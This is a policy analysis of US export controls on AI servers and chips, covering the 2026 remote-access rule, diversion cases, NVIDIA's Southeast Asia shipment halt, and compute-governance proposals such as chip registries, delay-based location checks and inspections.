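The United States restricts exports of AI servers as well as the chips inside them, even when a Taiwanese company builds the servers in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the rules, which first covered shipments to China and then shipments to Chinese companies in other countries. Since November 2026 they have also covered shipments to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Server makers have therefore had to learn more and more about who will use their machines.

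### How the rules cover a server

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered categories. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022), the October 2022 rule created category 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. A circuit board with eight controlled GPUs is an electronic assembly, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by shipping a server in pieces.

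The rules cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the user or the use within one foreign country. If Quanta ships a rack from Taiwan to Thailand, that is a reexport. If the Thai buyer then sells the rack to another company in Thailand, that is an in-country transfer.

BIS can regulate a shipment between two foreign countries because its rules extend to some goods that companies make abroad with American technology, including NVIDIA chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The rules often exempt a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. But BIS has warned that companies can't rely on this exemption for servers they have reason to know will go to a restricted data center, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The exemption would be unlikely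 to cover AI servers anyway, since GPUs made up nearly three quarters of the price of an H100 server.

Assembling a product in a third country doesn't avoid export controls either. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to South Korea for assembly and then to a restricted Chinese company. That was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). At the same rate, the penalty on a $3.65 million rack would be $7.3 million. An ODM earning a gross profit of $90,000 per rack, as in the earlier example, would need to build about 81 racks to pay it.

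### From the first rule to the diffusion rule

The 2022 thresholds depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so a powerful chip with slower connections could escape them. In October 2023 BIS replaced that test with performance density, which relates a chip's computing power to its size. It also began requiring licenses for shipments to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

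The more demanding change for server makers concerned ownership. From November 17, 2023, they needed a license to supply any company, wherever it was located, if its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule therefore treated a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore differently from a Singaporean company. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repeated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Data centers that had received equipment without the necessary license could keep using it for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026).

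The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that could no longer buy the most advanced chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips. A server maker could sell to a Malaysian cloud company without a license even if it suspected that the cloud company's customers were Chinese.

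In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to close this gap with a much broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a license for advanced chips sent anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and caps on how many chips most other countries could receive. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists further exceptions that mattered to the server business. One covered chips passing through a factory, provided the factory's owner was not Chinese. Another let selected companies from the United States and allied countries build data centers around the world under a single authorization, if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in those countries. This second exception would have suited hyperscalers far better than a neocloud with one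 site in Malaysia.

Small orders were also exempt, up to 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

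Companies did not have to comply with most of the diffusion rule until May 15, 2025, and by then the Trump administration had decided not to enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that BIS instead warned suppliers to treat a cloud company's training of AI models for Chinese customers as a red flag, a sign of a possible violation that they have to resolve before shipping. For the next 18 months, server makers had this warning about rented computing power but no numerical limit.

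### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On November 16, 2026, BIS issued a rule that formally withdrew the diffusion rule and added two license requirements, one based on who rents a data center's computing power and the other on where the hardware goes. The rule took effect three days later. The table combines these requirements with the older ones and uses "restricted companies" to mean companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

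| What the seller has to find out | When it needs a license |
|---|---|
| Who owns the buyer | The buyer is a restricted company, even if it takes delivery elsewhere |
| Who will use the data center | It provides restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP in total |
| Where the hardware is going | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American; the United Arab Emirates, unless BIS has approved everyone involved; or one of the countries already covered |
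| Whether BIS has put the buyer on its Entity List | The buyer is on the list; BIS usually refuses the license |

Twelve million TPP equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to an estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). They would fill 94 eight-GPU servers and cost about $25 million at the 2023 price. Newer GPUs are faster, so fewer of them reach the limit. The limit is less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a single customer import each year without a license.

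The limit applies to the total that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the data center. A site with 100,000 H100s would exceed it by renting out 1% of them to Chinese customers. Earlier in November, NVIDIA had told data center operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. An operator could meet NVIDIA's condition and still need a license under the new rule. It can't avoid the limit by dividing the computers among several buildings, because BIS counts data centers that share their work over a network as one.

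A server maker can't see who logs in to the machines it sells to a data center, so it has to rely on the data center's records. It must find out how the data center checks its clients and whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knew of a violation. The server maker must also tell the data center that it will need BIS's approval if it later serves restricted companies above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

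These checks are easiest in a direct sale to a hyperscaler, because the ODM knows who will run the servers and where. A branded maker that sells to a neocloud also has to learn about the neocloud's customers. Dell already reads neoclouds' contracts with their customers before giving the neoclouds credit, and those contracts should also help with the export check. The check is harder for a company that sells through resellers, since it may not deal with the data center.

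Consignment probably doesn't relieve an ODM of these duties. They fall on anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An ODM that ships a rack containing a customer's GPUs possesses them even though it never bought them.

Under the new requirements, an American cloud company can receive servers in Malaysia without a license if its supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. But the limit on serving Chinese customers also applies to American-run data centers abroad. The only notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

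Data centers that already provide a "significant" amount of computing power to restricted companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS also says some of this business was already illegal, because the 2023 ownership rule covered hardware for a data center if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the center's computing power. It says suppliers that broke the rule should report themselves. This interpretation surprised many companies, because BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to its rules.

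That earlier advice could also weaken BIS's position in court. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over this kind of cloud service, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. The firm's lawyers also note that BIS described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which they take as a sign of disagreement within the government.

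### Cases involving servers

In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers from Dell and Supermicro. Prosecutors accused them of misleading the suppliers about who would end up with the servers. Singapore's government said the servers had gone on to Malaysia.

The second case involves people inside a server maker. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a buyer in Southeast Asia. They said the scheme involved $2.5 billion of server sales and that the defendants used deception to get past the checks that should have revealed it. That sum equals about a tenth of Supermicro's 2025 server revenue by IDC's figures. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, and they have to prove the accusations against the defendants in court. Supermicro has continued to grow rapidly since the charges.

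Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and a major NVIDIA customer, is the third case. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that investigators asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025, and that NVIDIA put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the next month. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments announced they were investigating Megaspeed for possible crimes. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

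*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the case became a political scandal and that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12. In its account, he returned 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied NVIDIA's board.

On the day he returned, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would do almost nothing. BIS had left out Footnote 4, a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they come from. Since November 19, Megaspeed would have needed a license for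 such chips in Singapore even without the listing, and the listing means BIS will probably refuse it, so the omission matters mainly for less powerful chips.

#### Did diversion run mostly through small buyers?

All three cases involve intermediaries or a small cloud company, and none involves a hyperscaler that bought servers directly from an ODM. Three cases alone are weak evidence that diversion is less likely through direct sales. Direct sales make up about half of world server revenue, so if diversion were equally likely through either route, all three cases would fall outside the direct route by chance about one time in eight. Investigators may also look harder at small companies in Southeast Asia than at Microsoft. The route is also unknown in some cases, such as when NVIDIA's B300 GPUs turned up in a data center that China Telecom used and Tom's Hardware did not report how they got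 there.

There are better reasons to think hyperscalers rarely divert hardware. A hyperscaler buys servers to run in its own buildings, where missing racks would disrupt its business, and it could lose far more from a penalty than it could earn by reselling the servers. Resellers normally pass servers on, so a shipment to another company doesn't look unusual. A new cloud company has little history for a supplier to check.

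Renting differs from smuggling because the hardware never moves. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) cites an estimate that data centers in Malaysia and other foreign locations provide about 24% of China's AI computing capacity. A large, well-run cloud company could rent out computing power as easily as a small one, and much of this business appeared to be legal until November 2026. Direct purchasing by hyperscalers therefore makes smuggling less likely but does little to prevent Chinese companies from using the servers remotely.

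### NVIDIA stops shipments to four countries

On November 26, a week after the new rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Partners such as Dell and Supermicro reportedly told buyers there that NVIDIA would not allow their orders to ship. The story, which CNA republished as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, relied on three unnamed people. NVIDIA declined to comment, and neither Dell nor Supermicro responded.

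The Financial Times could not establish whether the halt was temporary. Indian Defense News described it as temporary and reported that NVIDIA had a way to release the delayed orders but no date for doing so. Neither report listed Brazil, although it faces the same license requirement.

NVIDIA could do this because it decides who gets its GPUs, so a server maker that ignored the instruction would risk waiting longer for them. One supplier could therefore stop sales by several competing server makers in four countries within a week, much faster than BIS could have contacted each seller and buyer.

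But Dell and Supermicro also had their own reasons to stop. Shipping without a required license would break the law, and they had had only days to work out which orders needed one. NVIDIA's power would be clearer if it had blocked an order that a server maker could legally ship, such as one for an American cloud company in Malaysia. It is unclear from the reports whether the halt included such orders. NVIDIA also has no control over servers with AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs, and stopping new shipments doesn't affect the GPUs already in Southeast Asia.

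#### What it cost buyers

Firmus, a neocloud backed by NVIDIA, is the clearest example of a legitimate buyer at risk. Earlier in 2026 it had announced two data center projects in Malaysia to support OpenAI, and Meta had agreed to rent computing power from its sites across Southeast Asia. The exemption depends on where the hardware's recipient is headquartered. Firmus is not an American company, so it would probably need a license even though the final users would be American.

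Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. After the halt, some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance was considering dropping the deal. The rule is meant to restrict this kind of business, so the stalled credit is better evidence that the rule works than that it harms innocent buyers. But the same bankers may become more cautious about other projects in the region, including those with no Chinese customers.

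A 90-day delay on the $3.65 million rack from the earlier example would also cost a manufacturer that borrowed at 6% a year about $54,000 in interest, more than half of its gross profit on the rack. On consignment, the customer would bear most of this cost.

Cloud companies also complained that nobody had told them how to comply, and one executive told the Financial Times during the 90 days that there was "no guidance on execution". BIS will review applications for the five countries case by case, considering how well each country controls exports and cooperates with American investigators, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A cloud company with careful records could therefore still have trouble if BIS distrusts the government where it operates. Before the halt, Malaysia had announced that data centers would have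 to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, which may help their applications.

The revenue at stake is hard to estimate. NVIDIA recorded $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. But that subsidiary also records some sales to Taiwan and China, so the figure is a poor measure of how many servers went to Southeast Asia.

### Three bills in the defense package

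Congress is close to writing stricter controls into law. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott approved adding three bills to the annual defense bill, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported. This was the last approval the three bills needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs to China and other countries of concern. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban in an updated draft, so the length may have changed in negotiations. The bill would also restrict remote access from China. This provision could matter even to companies that already follow the November rule, because a law would remove much of the doubt about BIS's authority.

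The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the inventory. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed this, calling the technology "untested, and potentially infeasible". On November 30, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where its processors are. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, although software that works for cooperative customers might still fail against smugglers.

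The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the United States would then apply its own restrictions to foreign toolmakers. An earlier version would have banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing certain machines already in China, but the current version would allow this with American permission. The act would affect server makers indirectly, by limiting how many AI chips Chinese factories can supply to Chinese server brands.

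The White House could still have asked for changes while the two chambers reconciled their versions. In 2025, NVIDIA, with the administration's support, had persuaded Congress at that stage to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. This time the three bills came through with few changes.

### China's own server makers

Chinese cloud companies were once among the ODMs' best customers. The controls prevent the ODMs from selling them the most advanced AI servers without a license, which leaves more of the Chinese market to domestic brands. Those brands can assemble servers but have trouble getting the chips.

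IEIT Systems is the brand most exposed to this problem, because it has built much of its AI business around other companies' accelerators. The United States put its parent, Inspur Group, on the Entity List in 2023. IEIT's server revenue fell slightly in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the world market grew quickly. Export controls are a likely cause, though IDC's figures don't separate their effect from that of competition at home.

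Huawei's AI servers use its own Ascend accelerators, so it doesn't need NVIDIA's permission or an American license to fill an order in China. However, it has been on the Entity List since 2019, and suppliers that ignore this can face large penalties. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to one of $36 million for selling Huawei about $72 million of sensors and software without a license. Huawei also depends on Chinese factories to make its chips, which can't buy the best foreign equipment.

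Huawei's AI servers are also risky to use outside China. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules, because the chips might contain or depend on American technology that Huawei had no license to use. A Malaysian cloud company that can't get NVIDIA servers would therefore endanger its relations with American suppliers by switching to Huawei.

According to CNA, China's leading AI labs rely heavily on NVIDIA's chips to develop their main models, particularly in the early stages of training, which need the most computing power. In January 2026 the Trump administration opened a legal route for them to buy some of these chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau considers license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The seller has to show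 that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips.

BIS approved about two dozen Chinese companies as buyers or server assemblers, so Chinese manufacturers would have done some of the work that Foxconn or Quanta does elsewhere. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. That is enough for about 110,000 servers with eight chips each. None of the chips had shipped by then. NVIDIA made some deliveries later but has since stopped selling the H200 to China, so Chinese assemblers have had little of this work.

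Lenovo has the most complicated position. It sells servers worldwide and has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, and its parent company is registered in Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China. It therefore appears to fall under the 2023 ownership rule, in which case NVIDIA would need a license or an exception to send advanced GPUs to a Lenovo factory, even outside China. Dell and HPE don't have this problem, so a customer planning a large AI data center may prefer them to Lenovo.

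## What supply concentration makes possible in compute governance

NVIDIA could halt server shipments to four countries within a week because Dell, Supermicro and their competitors all needed its GPUs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for using such dependence to govern AI. The paper, by 19 people at OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argues that computing power is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI development also requires.

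### Four properties of computing power

Their argument rests on four properties of computing power. It is detectable, because training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over a chip, while anyone with a program or dataset can pass on a copy. It is quantifiable, because an official can count chips and look up their speed. It also comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies design and make the chips and new competitors need years to catch up.

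Sastry and colleagues rate computing power high on all four. Algorithms are hard to detect, and talent is harder to measure than chips. Trained models are even harder to control, because a thief can copy one and run it on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that governments need rules about how companies develop AI, not only about how people use it.

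Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules against reckless projects. The paper is more a survey of options than a program, because its authors disagree about which of these policies would be desirable.

The fourth property matters a great deal. A satellite can find a large data center, but the paper notes that most large data centers contain ordinary servers. To learn how many accelerators are inside, a government needs records from somebody who made, sold or installed them. The paper's outline of the supply chain goes from chip testing to distribution to data centers, with no separate step for building servers. Yet server makers handle nearly every accelerator, and some of them know things the chip designer does not.

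### Who could count the chips or stop them

The table compares four kinds of company that handle an accelerator after it leaves the chip factory or decide where it goes.

| | How many companies | What they can know | Can they refuse? | Who can compel them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | One has 86% of the market | Each chip's identity and first buyer | Yes, and server makers have no close substitute | United States |
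| Tray assembler | Three build 80% to 90% of NVIDIA's racks | Which chips are in which rack, and the delivery address | Yes, but the customer may find another assembler | Taiwan, the United States and countries with factories |
| Seller | ODMs, several large brands and many resellers | The buyer's finances and plans, but little after a resale | Yes, but the buyer can try another seller | The seller's home country, and the United States through export rules |
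| Data center operator | A few hyperscalers and many neoclouds | Where each chip is and who rents it | It can refuse to rent out chips | The operator's home country and the country where the data center stands |

NVIDIA is the obvious starting point for compute governance. Its main competitors outside China, including AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom, are also American, so the US government can compel nearly all the important chip designers. NVIDIA has to estimate who ends up using its GPUs, but consignment can make its information more accurate. Under consignment, a hyperscaler buys the GPUs itself and hires a manufacturer such as Quanta to put them into racks, so NVIDIA's direct customer is also the operator. If Quanta or Dell buys the GPUs, NVIDIA depends on what that company reports.

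Assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron connect and test the GPUs in every rack they complete, so they could record each chip's identity and the rack's destination. The level of detail in their records isn't public. The American government can inspect their plants in Texas, and its export rules also apply to racks they ship from Taiwan. But it needs the local government's help to send inspectors into a plant in Taiwan or Mexico.

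Sellers are harder to supervise because there are so many of them. Dell reads a neocloud's contracts, but a reseller with an order for ten servers may know little more than the next buyer's name. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), on how smugglers exploit this. A shell company or distributor imports the GPUs legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them to China, and then the shell company disappears. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. In September 2026, the research group C4ADS (2026) described several routes that were still active, including purchases by universities.

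The operator has the best information. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips, and others in its data centers, for security. There are many operators, but a few own most of the computing power. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centers contain the vast majority of AI chips, when weighted by performance.

The United States briefly required operators to share some of this information. A 2023 executive order required companies with very large clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari considers the order proof that such reporting is practical (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026), but nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to hide something.

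### A chip registry

Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry of advanced AI chips. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors would check the registry against the hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests making the last recorded holder responsible if a chip goes missing. This would give distributors a reason to report sales promptly and identify their buyers.

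It would be hard to keep newly made chips off a chip registry. Sastry and colleagues compare unregistered chips to "ghost guns", privately made firearms without serial numbers, but they consider it very difficult to build a secret factory that could make chips anywhere near the state of the art. The registry could get its first count from TSMC's packaging plants and then use the assemblers' records to match chips to racks.

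The larger problem is keeping the list accurate afterward. KGI forecasts 65,000 to 70,000 NVIDIA racks for 2026. At 72 GPUs each, they would hold 4.7 to 5.0 million GPUs, so losing track of 1% would leave about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Even if those 50,000 chips were no faster than H100s, their combined computing power would be more than 60 times what a data center may now provide to restricted Chinese companies before its suppliers need a license. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Running at 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s could perform that many in about six days. If a single group got most of the missing chips, an error rate that would be excellent for most inventories could therefore hide a serious AI project.

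Auditors could detect a large loss by checking a small random sample of chips. If 50,000 of almost five million registered chips were missing, or about 1%, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. For the same chance of detecting a loss of 10,000, auditors would have to sample about 1,450. Finding three missing chips wouldn't show where the other 49,997 went, so the auditors would have to work out what the three had in common, such as a distributor, and investigate from there.

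A registry also needs to record chips that break. If 2% of the GPUs failed each year and operators discarded them without reporting it, about 100,000 chips would be missing for innocent reasons, twice as many as in the 1% example. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) would therefore require owners to report decommissioning, among other events. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a registry without routine, credible checks could become symbolic.

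### Refusing to ship

Without a registry or new technology, a supplier can already refuse to ship to a customer, but it has to recognize that customer first. Huawei allegedly got over two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. TSMC apparently didn't know who its customer was, even though it had about as much market power as a supplier can have.

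Whether a supplier refuses a sale also depends on how serious it thinks diversion is. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in early October 2026 NVIDIA said the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had. By the end of November, after the Megaspeed scandal and the new export rule, NVIDIA had reportedly stopped shipments to four countries and announced mandatory tracking. A company can reverse its own policy just as quickly, so a government that wants predictable refusals has to write the conditions into law.

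### Measuring location by delay

Each modern NVIDIA GPU contains a unique secret key that it can use to prove its identity. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several ways to locate chips and found that the most promising ones combine this proof with a measurement of time. Satellite navigation would be a poor alternative because, according to Transformer, its signals are too weak to get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake.

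The method needs trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. A landmark server sends the GPU a new random message, the GPU signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because the message is different each time.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a GPU's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the GPU must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delay.

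Suppose the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 1,900 kilometers from the nearest parts of mainland China and Hainan. A GPU that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be there, but one that takes 20 milliseconds could be. A server in Hanoi is less than 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a GPU would have to answer in little more than a millisecond to show that it was still in Vietnam.

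A cheater can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. A slow answer is inconclusive, since the network may be busy or the cheater may have delayed it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to a round trip of a third of a millisecond. That is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to distinguish between neighboring data centers. The method also can't show who is renting the chip.

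The secret key is the weak point, because smugglers who extracted it could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer location checks in place of a GPU already in China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognized up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, but a working system would have to tell millions apart.

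The software update and landmark servers would cost little. Transformer reports estimates of less than $1 million for the update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 servers. The servers would therefore cost at most $12.5 million a year, less than four GB300 racks at the earlier example price of $3.65 million each. Spread over one year's output of NVIDIA racks, the servers' annual cost is under $3 per GPU.

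The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA as a member, has publicly called the tracking in the Chip Security Act potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm the conversation.

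Neoclouds outside the United States will have to use NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest (2026) describes it as a program on the operator's server that sends data about the GPUs to an online service run by NVIDIA. The operator can use the service to show American auditors which GPUs it has and where they are. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 2% of the number KGI expects manufacturers to put into NVIDIA racks in 2026. According to Voltgrid News, NVIDIA has not said when the requirement begins, and only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs support signed proof of identity. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA has announced no penalties for operators that don't comply.

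Neither system can find a GPU that is switched off. This is a serious gap, because smugglers often move GPUs before anyone has installed them. Regulators could partly close it by setting a deadline. If a GPU hadn't answered a landmark server within, say, 60 days of delivery, its last recorded holder would get a call, though a smuggler would have had those 60 days to disappear.

### Inspections

Inspectors can find hardware that is switched off, and they can start immediately. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends saving visits for high-risk exports because visits take a lot of labor. An auditor could also direct a live video tour, which is cheaper but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated video. Avellar suggests using delay measurements for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Researchers at CSET, a policy center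 at Georgetown University, also found delay measurements more cost-effective than visits and thought the best system would combine the measurements with a few inspections.

Rack-scale systems may have made inspection visits more practical. If an inspector could check 50 racks a day, 70,000 racks would take 1,400 working days, or about a year's work for six people, plus travel. The same GPUs in eight-GPU servers would fill about 630,000 machines. Each rack would also have to run a program that verifies the identity of every GPU, because an inspector who only counted racks would miss any GPUs that had been removed.

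BIS would struggle to do even this by itself. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for 2027, which Avellar doubts would be enough. NVIDIA made that much profit about every 15 hours in autumn 2026. Avellar suggests that BIS could accredit independent auditors. NVIDIA already checks some customers' sites after delivery, but an auditor that doesn't sell GPUs would have less reason to overlook a problem at a large customer. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act would accept physical inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. Sworn statements would do the least to stop the shell companies that Grunewald describes.

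### Verifying an international agreement

Export controls mainly require one government to supervise companies. In an agreement to limit AI development, the United States and China would each have to convince the other that it was not cheating.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide locating chips into two parts. Governments would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories. They would then make sure the chips stay there, with security cameras at first and perhaps later with tamper-resistant devices on the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because a country could spread a training run over many small sites. The chips for those sites would still have to come from a few factories.

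Barnett describes a stricter system. Governments would ban training runs above a certain size, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and allow new chips to go only to those centers. If they didn't trust the monitoring technology, they could switch the chips off and let the other side's inspectors confirm that they were off, but they would lose the economic benefits of using them.

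Concentration makes the first part of this work much easier. Inspectors at TSMC's packaging plants and at Foxconn's, Quanta's and Wistron's rack factories could see most new NVIDIA systems before they reached a customer. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also proposes random visits to chip factories to look for unregistered production. Taiwan, Mexico and any other country with a rack factory would have to agree to such visits. Each manufacturer would also have to protect its customers' designs from foreign inspectors.

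Showing what the chips are doing is much harder. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records are available now. Devices that count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to reach enough data centers. So the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready. A government could start a registry much sooner. Avellar argues that export controls are useful for testing methods that a treaty might need later.

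### Does direct purchasing help?

Direct purchasing shortens the chain of companies that have to keep records. A GPU that goes from NVIDIA to Quanta to Microsoft changes hands twice, while one that goes from NVIDIA to Quanta, Dell, a reseller and then a neocloud changes hands four times. If 0.25% of chips go missing from the records at each handover, about 25,000 out of five million go missing in the shorter chain and about 50,000 in the longer one. Fraud isn't evenly spread across handovers, but each additional company creates another opportunity for it.

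The buyers are also easier to check. A regulator can learn a good deal about Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and keep that knowledge up to date, but it has to check each new neocloud from scratch. A neocloud may also go bankrupt, and its creditors could then sell the GPUs to someone the original seller doesn't know.

Still, the brands' recent gains matter less than the ODM Direct figures suggest. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most NVIDIA racks whether Dell or an ODM sells them, so a registry that started at the assembler would include both kinds of sale. Many of the brands' large sales also go to only a few places. Dell's AI backlog, for example, covers nearly 100 sites, which is few enough to visit.

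The size of an order may be a better guide to risk than the purchasing route. A smuggler can hide 750 H100s more easily than a billion-dollar data center, and 750 are enough to reach the new limit on computing power for restricted companies. Governments that relied on information about hyperscalers' direct purchases would miss many of these smaller orders. A registry that covered every rack and eight-GPU server from the assembler onward would include them, but it would require many more records.

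### Objections

#### Concentration may not last

Ansari argues that governments are running out of time to take advantage of concentrated chip manufacturing. Some steps in the supply chain show signs of becoming less concentrated. Servers with custom chips have more than doubled their share of accelerated-server revenue in a year, and more companies are learning to build NVIDIA's racks. But a Google TPU and an NVIDIA GPU can both depend on TSMC, so more competition among designers doesn't necessarily mean more factories to watch. Barnett thinks a way of making advanced chips without huge factories is unlikely to appear soon, since new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature.

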